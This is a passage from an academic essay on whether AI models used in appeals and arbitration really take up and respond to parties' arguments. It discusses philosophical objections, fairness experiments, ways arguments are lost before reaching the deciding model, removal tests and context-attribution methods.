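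Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, starts instead from the premise that considering an argument takes an understanding that comes from living a human life. Discussing Nevada's appeals tool, he rejects the comparison between such a tool and a law clerk. A clerk, he argues, applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while a program that predicts the next token can only simulate engagement with the case. It has no felt experience through which to grasp what losing benefits would do to someone. The premise has some merit, since a referee who has worked nights may see at once why one person cannot look after thirty residents. But many referees have never worked a night shift. They learn what it involves from testimony, as a model would have to, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them.

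Pasquale's other argument applies however capable models become. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case in which a minister had relied on a summary of representations when the statute required him to consider them himself. If thinking is a duty that an official cannot delegate, neither a brilliant human assistant nor a model that understood everything could perform it for him. Pasquale would exempt simple matters with low stakes, such as a ticket for a driver whom a camera filmed passing a red light, but the care worker's appeal is neither simple nor low-stakes.

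A further objection is that a person must answer for the decision. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) asks whether English courts should enforce the output of a fully autonomous AI system in a construction dispute if both companies had agreed to be bound by it. He argues that they should not, even if the system were more accurate and consistent than any human. Drawing on Aristotle, Dworkin, Fuller and Habermas, he treats adjudication as a human practice with two minimum conditions. A person must own the result as their judgment and answer for it, and the process must remain open to supervision by the courts. He does not require written reasons, since English law lets the parties to an arbitration do without them. A signature on the award is more important, because it identifies someone who has accepted responsibility for it. The premise is that a binding decision needs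 an author whom others can criticise and who can take the criticism as a reason to act differently next time.

Meliniotis expects the objection that human judges are also often opaque and rationalise their decisions afterwards. He replies that their biases at least vary from person to person, and that a party can challenge a particular judge, whereas one AI system could carry the same hidden bias into every case it decided. He worries even more about adjudicators who work with AI than about AI on its own. An adjudicator who lets a model pick out the issues and draft the reasons may go from writing decisions to editing them, and eventually to merely publishing them.

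### What a pattern of response leaves unanswered

A functionalist can reply to all three objections that responding to an argument just is having the right pattern of response. If a model's decisions vary with the merits of staffing arguments across hundreds of files, then the model responds to those arguments, and correlations or circuits are merely how it does so. We apply much the same standard to one another, since we accept that a referee weighed the evidence without inspecting her brain. A good pattern also means that a better argument would have had a better chance of succeeding, and the claimant badly needs that to be true.

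This reply refutes the claim that a model cannot respond to arguments in any sense, but it doesn't address all of the critics' concerns. It relies on the only version of the question that an agency can test, which makes that version a practical place to start.

A pattern of responses covers only the cases that someone has tried. If a system understands the arguments, we can normally expect it to perform as well in cases that nobody has tried. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which ungrammatical distracting text cut the accuracy of some reading systems from over 75 percent to 7 percent. Those systems are long obsolete and current models are far harder to throw off, but the experiment shows that good scores on ordinary cases can conceal a shallow method. The functionalist's best answer is to test more widely and look inside the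 model, which reduces the doubt but does not remove it.

Answerability depends more on institutions than on minds. A model cannot be called to account in the way Meliniotis requires, and a better pattern of decisions would not change that. A person can still answer for a model's output. Meliniotis says that such output might merit enforcement if a person adopted and owned it, though he doubts that busy adjudicators would do so. The referee must therefore know enough about the care worker's case to defend the refusal as his own. Evidence that the model responds well to staffing arguments may make it reasonable for him to start from its draft, but he still has to form his own view of her case.

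It is harder to say whether a machine can show respect. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, observes that we are content for a machine to perform surgery if it does it well, but that law may draw its authority from people deliberating with one another. If so, a machine's ruling might lack something that makes law binding, even if it were identical to a person's. As discussed earlier in connection with *Osborn*, a similar reason for holding hearings is that they treat people as able to explain themselves. An agency shows the care worker some respect if it builds a system in which her explanation can change the result, and none otherwise. Whether she is also owed another person's attention is a moral question that measuring a model can't answer.

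### Whether a hearing before a machine seems fair

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on whether Americans see a machine's decision as procedurally fair, and whether a hearing changes their view. The first, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants from a nationally representative sample. Each read one story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow how the decision was made. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

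Fairness ratings were 0.466 points lower on average when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised them by 0.297 and an understandable decision by 0.305, and the researchers found no significant sign that the gap between human and machine grew with the stakes. The second experiment, in March 2021, had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story. Ratings were 0.578 lower for the algorithm, while a hearing raised them by 0.287 and an understandable decision by 0.295. Those two increases total 0.582, so participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues also found no evidence that a hearing raised ratings less before an algorithm than before a human, although many people might expect it to be pointless before an algorithm.

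They then tried to explain the penalty. Beliefs about the decision-maker's accuracy accounted for 29.3 percent of it, and beliefs about its thoroughness for 27.3 percent. Beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a chance to voice his arguments for only 2 percent. These shares depend on strong statistical assumptions that the experiment could not check, so they are suggestive at best. If they are roughly right, people object to machine judges mainly because they expect them to do the job badly, and the objection could fade as machines improve. The participants were all in the United States, read about someone else's case, and answered before chatbots were widely used.

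Perceived fairness matters in practice because people are more willing to obey decisions they regard as fair, but it doesn't show whether the machine considered anything. In the version with a hearing, participants read that John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could evaluate his credibility and emotions. They had to take this on trust. They would have given the same ratings to a sham hearing described in the same words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and mention long hearings that never change an outcome and soothing explanations that are untrue. The care worker could leave such a hearing satisfied, with no way of knowing that the software had discarded the transcript.

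## Whether the argument reaches the model that decides

Software often selects which parts of a file the deciding model receives, though it seldom discards a whole transcript. An argument can be lost at several points, and the claimant usually gets no notice. Uptake is still the easiest of the four conditions to check, because an agency can save the exact text the model received and compare it with what the party filed, without running any experiments.

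### From upload to prompt

Suppose the care worker uploads a typed letter, phone photographs of her two written complaints and a copy of the night rota. One of these files may never arrive, even though she thinks it has. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 list a fault of this kind, since fixed, on the platform where the non-profit runs some of its private arbitrations. A user who picked a file that was too large and then cancelled could still see a success message.

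Next, the software turns each document into text. It can copy the characters from a typed file, but with a photograph it has to work out the letters from the image, and it may read 30 residents as 3 or skip the handwriting. It can also lose the layout of a table. If the rota shows one name against each night and the software reads down the columns instead of across the rows, it produces a list of dates followed by a list of names, and the text no longer shows that she worked alone. Some models can take in page images directly, which removes this step, but they can misread an image too.

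Many systems then split the text into passages of a few hundred words to make it searchable. The split may fall between "I complained twice in writing" and "nobody ever answered", and a passage containing only the second statement is of little use because it leaves out the complaints.

The program converts the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the query's. A hearing transcript of 45,000 words makes 150 passages of 300 words, so if the program passes on the 20 closest matches, the deciding model receives 13 percent of the hearing. If the query is "Did the claimant have good cause to resign?", a passage in which the claimant says "there were thirty of them and only me" might rank twenty-first and be left out, because it mentions neither resigning nor a cause. The agency usually writes the query, so the search is most likely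 to miss an issue that the agency did not think of.

Other systems have a model summarise the file. If a claimant argues that one worker had thirty residents to look after, the model may write only that she "was unhappy with staffing levels". This loss is harder to spot than a failed search, because a search returns either her own words or nothing, whereas a summary may mention staffing but leave out her argument.

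Finally, the software assembles the prompt, the complete text the deciding model receives. It contains the agency's instructions, the relevant law and whatever remains after the earlier steps. If the prompt is too long for the model's context window, the software has to cut something. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long inputs and removed the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window. In a hearing where the agency speaks first and the employer last, this method could remove the care worker's evidence.

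### Asking the parties to check the summary

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, launched in November 2025, tries to catch such losses by showing the parties what the software made of their case. Both sides must agree to use it. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files a brief overview of the dispute, states the amount at stake and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree and respond. The two sides then take turns filing submissions with their statements, evidence and legal authorities. The AI and the human arbitrator consider only these submissions, so they will not consider a point that a party makes in the opening overview but leaves out of its submissions, even if the software works perfectly.

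The software next extracts each party's claims, the elements of each claim (what the party has to prove), the supporting evidence and the legal arguments. It shows the party a summary, which the party can confirm or edit. Bridget McCormack, chief executive of the American Arbitration Association, summarizes this step as the question "Did I get it right?" in the association's podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. The software then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator to read.

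After that, the parties see nothing until the final award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. The software analyses the key issues, the human arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis, and the software then drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. Under the association's rules, the parties agree to let the AI make a "preliminary decision", though the association stresses that a person decides every case. Because the AI drafts the award, the AI Arbitrator contains a deciding model.

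Confirmation by the parties is good evidence that a summary is accurate. The person who made an argument is most likely to notice that a summary has weakened it, and she sees the summary before the decision, when a correction can still help. In the British asylum system, by contrast, the Home Office's own experts checked a small sample of the summaries. McCormack argues that judges have too many cases ever to offer parties this kind of check. Confirmation is weaker evidence if a party clicks through without reading, or doesn't know which details matter legally. The care worker might accept "complained about staffing" without realising it mattered that she complained in writing.

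A party's confirmation that the case summary is accurate cannot prove that the summary affected the award. Suppose a roofer claims an unpaid bill. The builder replies that the roof was three weeks late, and the roofer answers that the builder delivered the tiles late. The summary reports both points correctly, and the roofer confirms it. The analysis then treats the roof's delay as the only issue, and the draft award cuts his payment. The record of his confirmation would be the same whether or not the late tiles influenced the draft. His later comments on the summary go to the human arbitrator. If the drafting model does not also receive them, a correction could reach the arbitrator without changing the draft.

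The American Arbitration Association has published a list of faults that could affect an argument after a party has filed it correctly. In July 2026 the platform sometimes reported that a claimant had not filed a position statement, the document that sets out a party's claims and arguments, when the claimant had. It also sometimes failed to show the case summary or to produce an analysis of a key issue. A release that month also fixed two other faults: the software did not always retrieve supporting documents, and it could use an unfinished issue analysis to determine an award. The association does not say how many cases these faults affected, and a wrong notice may leave the underlying file intact. But parties cannot see the issue analysis, so they could not have discovered that it was unfinished by checking the summary, however carefully they did so.

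The human arbitrator might catch an omission by reading the original submissions. The draft award cites the record, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. These citations help the arbitrator spot a fact the model invented, but not an argument the draft leaves out, because a missing argument has no citation to follow. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, also warns of automation bias, reviewers' tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it may be wrong.

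The tool still handles only two-party commercial and construction disputes that are about money and decided on documents alone, and it is not available for binding arbitration in California. It seems to have expanded beyond construction recently, since the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* still described a construction-only service on 17 July 2026. The National Law Review reported a ceiling of $25,000 on construction claims, although the February 2026 rules set no such limit. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, noted that the tool had not issued its first award by March 2026, so at that point nobody could know how well party confirmation worked in a completed case.

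### How much summaries leave out

Researchers have found that models summarising legal text omit information much more often than they make errors. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) used 1,049 Canadian legal decisions averaging about 4,400 words, in which annotators had marked the sentences that state an issue, a reason or a conclusion. Those sentences make up less than 8 percent of the decisions but about two thirds of the summaries that experts wrote, so a good summariser has to find the small part of each decision that matters.

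Elaraby and Litman broke each important argument into single facts. A second model then labelled each fact as present in the summary, missing from it or misrepresented. They scored the summaries as follows:

coverage of one argument = facts correctly present in the summary / facts in the argument

score of the summary = average coverage across all the important arguments

Eight small open models from 2024 scored between 0.54 and 0.73 on the full set, against 0.98 for the experts' summaries. The experts' score mainly confirms that the measure works, because experts also chose what counted as important. The best model left out 28 percent of the facts and got 3 percent wrong. On a subset of 100 decisions, the models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons. A party needs the opposite, because a summary like "The claimant says she had good cause" keeps her conclusion but leaves out everything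 that might persuade someone of it.

Newer models seem to have improved less than one might expect. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on the same decisions. The model scored 0.742, but the set-up differed, so this result is only loosely comparable with the earlier scores. The largest models may well do better, but an agency with thousands of files to summarise has a reason to choose a cheap one.

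Cheap models can also improve with little effort. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.66 when told to summarise and 0.70 when told to list the arguments first. After training on summaries written by a larger model, it scored 0.78, and the share of facts it omitted fell from 30 to 17 percent. Across the models tested, most of the gain came from about ten training examples. If an agency keeps using a summariser that omits many facts, it can't really blame the state of the technology.

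These figures do not transfer directly to a benefits appeal. The texts were judges' decisions, not claimants' letters, and a summary of about 250 words has to leave something out. The automated scores also correlated only moderately with expert ratings, at roughly 0.6, so they are a better guide to a model's average performance than to the quality of any single summary. Even so, the figures give a court little reason to assume that a summary includes an argument just because the summary reads well.

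### Giving the model the whole file

An agency can avoid these losses by putting the full file in the prompt. Frank Rossi, the chief operating officer of the American Arbitration Association, suggested that AI might be a better listener than a human because it takes in the entire argument and doesn't get distracted. A model processes every token in its context window, but how well it uses them depends on the length of the file and the task.

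Earlier models used the beginning and end of a long input much better than the middle. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) reports that newer models have largely overcome this problem, and *SCOUT* (2026) describes the leading models as nearly perfect at finding one planted fact. Combining many details from different places is harder. In the GPT-5 comparison, all four models performed markedly worse when given more than 5,000 social media posts, or about 70,000 tokens, and at 20,000 posts their accuracy was only 50 to 53 percent. GPT-5's flags were still right about 95 percent of the time, so most of its mistakes must have been omissions.

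Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. One task required a model to retrieve the right item from among several very similar ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 88 out of 100 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but only 47 when the average included inputs of up to a million. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 85 to 50. Across all the tasks, the average decline was 24 percent, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 declined only 8.5 percent. Some of the decline may have occurred because the program cut the middle out of inputs too long for a model's context window. Developers have since released stronger models, so the wide gaps between models are more useful than the exact scores. Because of those gaps, an agency has to test the model it uses, on files as long as its own.

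Accuracy can also fall at more ordinary input lengths. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median loss of accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, and most of the models invented more answers.

Even after a five-hour hearing, the care worker's file, including exhibits, might be only about 80,000 tokens long, a size the best models handle well. An agency should therefore give the deciding model her full submission and keep any summary as a guide for the referee. A 250-word summary probably leaves out more of her case than a strong model would overlook in the full text, though none of these studies compared the two methods on the same files.

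### Counting the arguments that arrived

An agency can measure uptake with a simple ratio:

coverage = arguments present in what the deciding model received / arguments the party submitted

Suppose the deciding model receives only this summary of the care worker's appeal: "Claimant says her manager told her to quit or face dismissal. She was unhappy with staffing levels. The employer's account was late." The table compares this summary with her submission.

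| Argument | Facts or points she submitted | What the summary preserves |
|---|---|---|
| She did not really resign | Her manager told her to quit; the alternative was dismissal | Both |
| She had good cause | One worker at night; thirty residents; two written complaints; nothing changed | None |
| The employer's account was late | It came after the deadline; the agency should have disregarded it | The first |

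A reviewer who counts any mention of an argument's subject finds all three arguments and reports 100 percent coverage. A reviewer who counts only arguments that arrived in full finds one of three, or 33 percent. Elaraby and Litman's method gives (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3, or 50 percent. The strict count fits the definition of uptake best, but the reviewer must be allowed to ignore details that could not matter to anyone.

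People also dispute how many arguments a submission contains. A lawyer might split the staffing argument into one about unsafe conditions and one about the employer's failure to answer her complaints. The strict score would then fall to 25 percent, even though the summary had not changed. An agency should have reviewers list the arguments before they see what the model received, and should publish the rules they followed.

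When a system has several steps, losses accumulate even though each step might look acceptable on its own. Suppose text extraction preserves 98 percent of arguments, retrieval 90 percent and summarising 75 percent. If the steps fail independently, 66 percent of arguments (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.75) reach the deciding model.

High average coverage can also hide a group of people whose arguments often fail to reach the model. Suppose a sample of appeals contains 600 arguments and 540 of them reach the model, for coverage of 90 percent. That total could include 490 of 500 typed arguments but only 50 of 100 handwritten ones. The agency should report coverage separately for handwritten submissions, and also for arguments that would decide a case if they were right, because losing one of those does far more harm than losing a minor point.

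Counting matters even more when thousands of people comment on one proposal. United States agencies that propose a regulation must generally invite public comments and consider the relevant ones, and courts expect them to answer the significant points. A language model can sort comments into themes much faster than staff can. But suppose 10,000 people comment on a rule that would move all benefit applications online. 9,990 repeat the same three objections, and ten point out that one county has no broadband. A summary of the three objections would cover 99.9 percent of the comments but only three of the four arguments. The county's problem may be significant even if few people mention it. The software should therefore list every comment that fits none of its themes, and an official should read those in full.

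## Testing whether the decision changes when an argument is removed

Once the staffing argument has reached the deciding model intact, the agency can find out whether it affects the outcome by deleting it and having the model decide the appeal again. This removal test measures the difference between two probabilities:

effect of the argument = P(appeal allowed with the argument) − P(appeal allowed without it)

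A single draft reveals neither probability, so the agency has to estimate both by repetition:

1. Save the exact text the model received, along with the model's version, instructions and settings.
2. Make a copy of the text without the argument.
3. Have the model decide both versions many times, writing the whole decision afresh each time.
4. Compare how often the appeal succeeds in each version.

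The first step is easy to get wrong, because companies often offer a model under a name that always points to the newest version. In the main experiment of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the researchers called one model by such a name and did not log which version they were using, so they had to rely on a second experiment from the same day in which they did log it.

The second step takes judgment. The care worker wrote about staffing in her letter and repeated it at the hearing, and the employer replied that its staffing was lawful. If the agency leaves that reply in the file, the model can still infer what she complained about, but deleting it removes part of the employer's case. The agency could test one copy with the reply and one without it, and report both results.

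Take a closer version of her appeal, in which a colleague has confirmed that the manager threatened to dismiss her. All the numbers here are invented. With the staffing argument, 124 of 200 runs allow the appeal, a rate of 0.62. Without it, 62 of 200 do, a rate of 0.31. The estimated effect is therefore 0.31, and its 95 percent interval is

0.31 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 200) = 0.31 ± 0.09

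or about 0.22 to 0.40. The argument doubled her chance of winning, and luck in the draws is a very unlikely explanation. With only 20 runs of each version, the interval would stretch from 0.02 to 0.60. Small effects need more runs. If the argument raised her chance from 5 to 12 percent, as in the earlier example, 200 runs of each version would put the effect anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.12. At the two minutes a draft that a Nevada official reported, 400 runs would take about 13 hours one after another, but the agency could run many at the same time.

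### How often the decision changes by itself

The agency would learn almost nothing from running each version once. At a rate of 0.62, two runs of the identical file produce different decisions 47 percent of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38). This is the file's noise baseline, meaning how often the decision changes when nothing legally significant has changed. A run with the argument and a run without it produce different decisions 55 percent of the time, which is hardly more.

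In hard cases, a model's decision can change often even when no argument is removed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions based on federal appeals that had split the judges two to one. They put each question to three models 20 times, at a temperature of zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A legal expert compared opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in either; the model had weighed the arguments differently.

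Those models are obsolete, and more recent measurements are mostly lower. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which asked models to judge how persuasive a reply was, GPT-5.5's answers varied across three runs on 10.2 percent of the items. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), only 2 of 200 evaluations by model judges changed on a rerun. But in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), 14.7 percent of decisions on close refund and insurance requests changed on a rerun.

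An agency cannot use any of these figures as its baseline and has to measure one on the disputed file, because the noise is concentrated in close cases. When one model in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* graded the same chemistry answers five times, its verdict changed only on items where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

The interval around 0.31 covers only random variation between runs. The decision might also depend on the argument's wording, so the agency should also run several paraphrases that keep its legal content. Suppose ten paraphrases, run 200 times each, give rates between 0.56 and 0.69. Chance alone would produce most of that spread, and the rate without the argument, 0.31, is far below all of them. If the paraphrases had given rates from 0.30 to 0.75, the agency could not have told whether the drop to 0.31 came from removing the argument or from changing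 the wording.

The kind of rewording can alter the result. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) compared free paraphrases by a language model with fixed templates wrapped around the original text. GPT-4o was nearly stable under the paraphrases, but under the templates it contradicted its own label on 44 percent of borderline items and 7 percent of clear ones. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), on how models interpret legal terms, notes that the model-written paraphrases in an earlier study sometimes changed the wording substantially. An agency should therefore use more than one kind of rewording and have a lawyer check that each preserves the argument.

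### What to put in the argument's place

Deleting a passage also shortens the file and moves everything after it, and either change might affect the model. The agency can separate these effects from the effect of the content by replacing the argument with other text of the same length.

| Version of the file | What the agency holds constant | What a changed decision suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Argument deleted | The rest of the text | The passage matters, whether for its content, length or position |
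| Irrelevant passage of equal length, such as one about the home's parking | Length and position as well | The content matters |
| Argument reversed: five workers at night, and she never complained | Length, position and subject | The claim about staffing matters, beyond the mere mention of it |
| Argument strengthened: three months of complaints | Subject and direction | The model is open to the argument, even if it lost as filed |

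If the parking passage gives a rate of 0.33, close to the 0.31 after deletion, length and position explain little of the effect. If the reversed argument gives 0.60, the model is probably reacting to the word "staffing" and ignoring what she said about it. If the reversed argument gives 0.15, that would be reassuring, but the drop from 0.62 would overstate how much her argument helped her, because a reversed argument is evidence against her.

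Models can fail the reversal test badly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a model judge whether answers in health conversations met a given criterion, and then reversed the answers. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. Some of the reversals may have been imperfect, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures.

Legal researchers have been deleting and replacing parts of case documents for several years. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) deleted sentences from the facts of Swiss cases and measured how the prediction changed. It also replaced the name of the lower court, about seven words in a 350-word document, and this sometimes reversed the predicted outcome. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) describes replacing single sentences in real judicial documents and submitting each version separately, so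 that the model could not compare them. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) changes the legal authority and keeps the facts the same.

For a refused appeal, the version with a strengthened argument is usually the most informative, because a model may properly consider an argument and still be right to reject it. It can also be correct for the decision to stay the same in every version. Suttle and Lillis expect a competent decision-maker to answer a straightforward question the same way whatever the parties argue.

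The refund study by Yao and colleagues shows why it can help to replace parts of a passage separately. They gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three similar past cases. They kept the request the same, but in some runs they switched only the past cases' recorded decisions, and in others only their facts. On 65 close requests, each run six times per condition, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 41.7 percentage points more often when the past cases were labelled "approve" instead of "deny".

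The facts of past cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions recorded, past cases that deserved approval led to 26.2 points fewer approvals than past cases that deserved denial. The customer's request may have looked weak beside the deserving cases. The drop was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so the model was not just correcting itself. Yao and colleagues also ran a control search that returned no cases, which showed that the search step alone did not explain the drop.

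A claimant could therefore harm her own case by citing good precedents. When the facts and labels of the past cases both favoured approval, the model approved 44.1 percent of requests, compared with 55.1 percent when it saw no past cases. That difference includes any effect of the search step. If the care worker attached three appeals that other night workers had won, simply deleting them might show a small negative effect and hide two large, opposing ones. The effects would probably be smaller in clearer cases, since Yao and colleagues chose requests that the model sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

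### When two arguments are each enough

Overdetermination, the problem raised earlier of two arguments that are each enough to win, becomes easier to handle with numbers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the care worker's chances are these:

| Arguments in the file | Chance that the model allows the appeal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Only the manager's threat | 0.9 |
| Only the staffing | 0.9 |
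| Both | 0.9 |

Together, the two arguments raised her chance from 0.1 to 0.9, but deleting either one alone from the full file leaves it at 0.9, so the measured effect of each is zero.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total change among the arguments. Start with a file that contains neither argument, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes when it enters. Then average over every possible order:

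- Threat first, staffing second: the threat earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the staffing earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.
- Staffing first, threat second: the staffing earns 0.8, and the threat earns 0.

Each argument averages (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, and the two values add up to the full change of 0.8.

That solves one problem but creates another. Imagine a model that allows the appeal only if it has both arguments, with a chance of 0.9 for both and 0.1 otherwise. Whichever argument enters second now earns 0.8, so each again averages 0.4. The Shapley values are the same for two arguments that duplicate each other and two that need each other. A measure of interaction tells them apart:

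interaction = P(both) − P(threat only) − P(staffing only) + P(neither)

The interaction between the two arguments is −0.8 when either is enough and +0.8 when the model needs both. An agency that wants to show it considered the staffing argument should publish all four success rates for the appeal, with both arguments, with each alone and with neither. The care worker can then see that the argument would have won the appeal on its own, which she could not learn from a value of 0.4.

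The number of versions doubles with each added argument. At 200 runs per version, three arguments require eight versions and 1,600 runs, while ten require 1,024 versions and more than 200,000 runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which defines Shapley values for whole documents, also finds exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by scoring how well each source supports each point in an answer and counting only the best source for each point. But a source can support a decision that the model reached for other reasons, so this method is better suited to dividing credit among publishers than to showing a claimant whether an argument affected the decision.

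An argument in the prompt can also duplicate something the model learned in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on a set of documents and then put passages from those documents in the prompt. Three of the four methods they tested scored passages by how the response's probability changed, and those scores tended to fall after the training. None of the four reliably distinguished information from the prompt from information learned in training. The best was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

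If the care worker quotes the state's rule on good cause, deleting the quotation may therefore have no effect, even if the model used it, because the model already knows the rule. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier traced 87.1 percent of answers to the supplied text when either that text or the model's memory was enough to answer the question. This is less of a problem for the facts of her case, because the model cannot have learned in training that she was alone with thirty residents.

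### Scoring every passage in a long file

After a five-hour hearing, the agency might not know which passages to test. Context attribution methods score every passage in a file by its influence on what the model wrote. The best-known method deletes passages many at a time. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, make 32 copies of the text and drop each sentence from each copy with a probability of one half. They do not ask for new responses. For each copy, they compute how probable the original response would have been, which takes one pass of the model over the text. They then fit a simple formula, called a surrogate model, that predicts this probability from the sentences present:

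log-odds of the response ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the copy contains the first sentence and 0 if not, and w₁ is that sentence's score. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). In the invented example, the staffing argument raised the log-odds of success from −0.80 to 0.49, so its score would be about 1.29.

One of their examples has 98 sentences, and 32 copies would normally be far too few to estimate 98 weights. The fitting method penalises non-zero weights, so most weights become zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of those sentences, but only slowly with the length of the file.

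A common test of accuracy is to delete new random sets of sentences and check whether the scores correctly rank the effects of those deletions. A perfect ranking gets a 1. ContextCite scored between 0.77 and 0.97 across the three tasks and three open models that Trinh and colleagues used. It takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response once.

The formula adds effects up, so it handles overdetermination badly. Fitted to the four rates above without the penalty, it would predict a 25 percent chance with neither argument, 75 percent with one and 96 percent with both. The true figures are 10, 90 and 90. Repetition makes this worse. If the care worker describes the staffing in five passages, a random copy leaves out any given four of them only one time in 16, so on average only two of the 32 copies would show what the remaining passage does alone.

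Attribution scores may also fail to show what influenced the decision. A sentence about the thirty residents can score highly because the draft repeats it, even if it had no influence on the refusal. The agency could score only the words "The appeal is denied", but if they come at the end, the method keeps the written reasons in place while it deletes parts of the file. If the staffing argument shaped those reasons, the score would not reflect that. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states a man's year of birth and then his age. The age follows from the previous sentence, so the method may find no source for it in the source text.

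*Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this by tracing influence backwards one step at a time, from the last statement to an earlier one and then to its source. Tracing this way improved ContextCite on every measure and for every model tested, but each ContextCite call took 64 passes. Attention-based methods took one pass and did better. On one benchmark, they found the original source 89.5 to 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 83.2 to 84.5 percent for ContextCite.

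Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that attribution requires. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, return to deleting one passage at a time. They avoid repeating calculations, test whole paragraphs before sentences, and use a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use the results of earlier deletions to choose the next one, which reduces the number of queries by up to 30 percent. Their method works on models that an agency can reach only through a vendor's interface, provided the vendor reveals word probabilities.

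In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) propose AT2, a method that uses the effects of many deletions to learn which attention weights predict a passage's influence. It can then estimate influence in a new file by combining those weights, without further deletions. AT2 matched methods that use many deletions, whereas a plain average of all the attention weights was unreliable.

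Two further methods look for combinations of passages that matter. *SPEX* (2025) can handle about 1,000 inputs, but needs some 20,000 passes for a text with 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the observation that when a large combination matters, smaller parts of it usually matter too. It needed about a tenth as many passes as *SPEX*, and its predictions were 15 to 25 percent more accurate than those of methods that score each input separately.

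In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues present the newest method, which estimates the effect of deleting each part of a prompt by slightly suppressing random mixtures of parts and measuring how the output changes. They prove that the number of passes through the model need not grow with the length of the prompt, and that no method of this kind can do fundamentally better. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the work. The proof assumes that the joint effects of many parts shrink quickly. Their measurements were consistent with this assumption, but they used a model with one billion parameters, far smaller than one an agency would use.

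| Method | Cost for one file | Access the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite | 32 passes | Probability of a given response |
| Liu and colleagues, AttriBoT | As little as 1/300 of deleting every passage in turn | The model's internals and a smaller related model |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues, AT2 | Less than half the time of one pass, after about 64,000 passes of training | Attention weights |
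| Butler and colleagues, ProxySPEX | About 2,000 passes for 100 passages | A numerical output, such as a probability |
| Liaw and colleagues | Depends on the permitted error, not the length | The model's internals |

Scores that take little compute to produce are not always good. Trinh and colleagues also checked whether the passages that each method ranked highest were enough to answer a question, and whether the model needed them. TracLLM, a search method for long texts introduced in *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), did best on average. On the largest model tested, its top three passages alone recovered all the accuracy that the full text provided. But removing those passages lost only 44 percent of that accuracy, because the remaining ones contained much of the same information.

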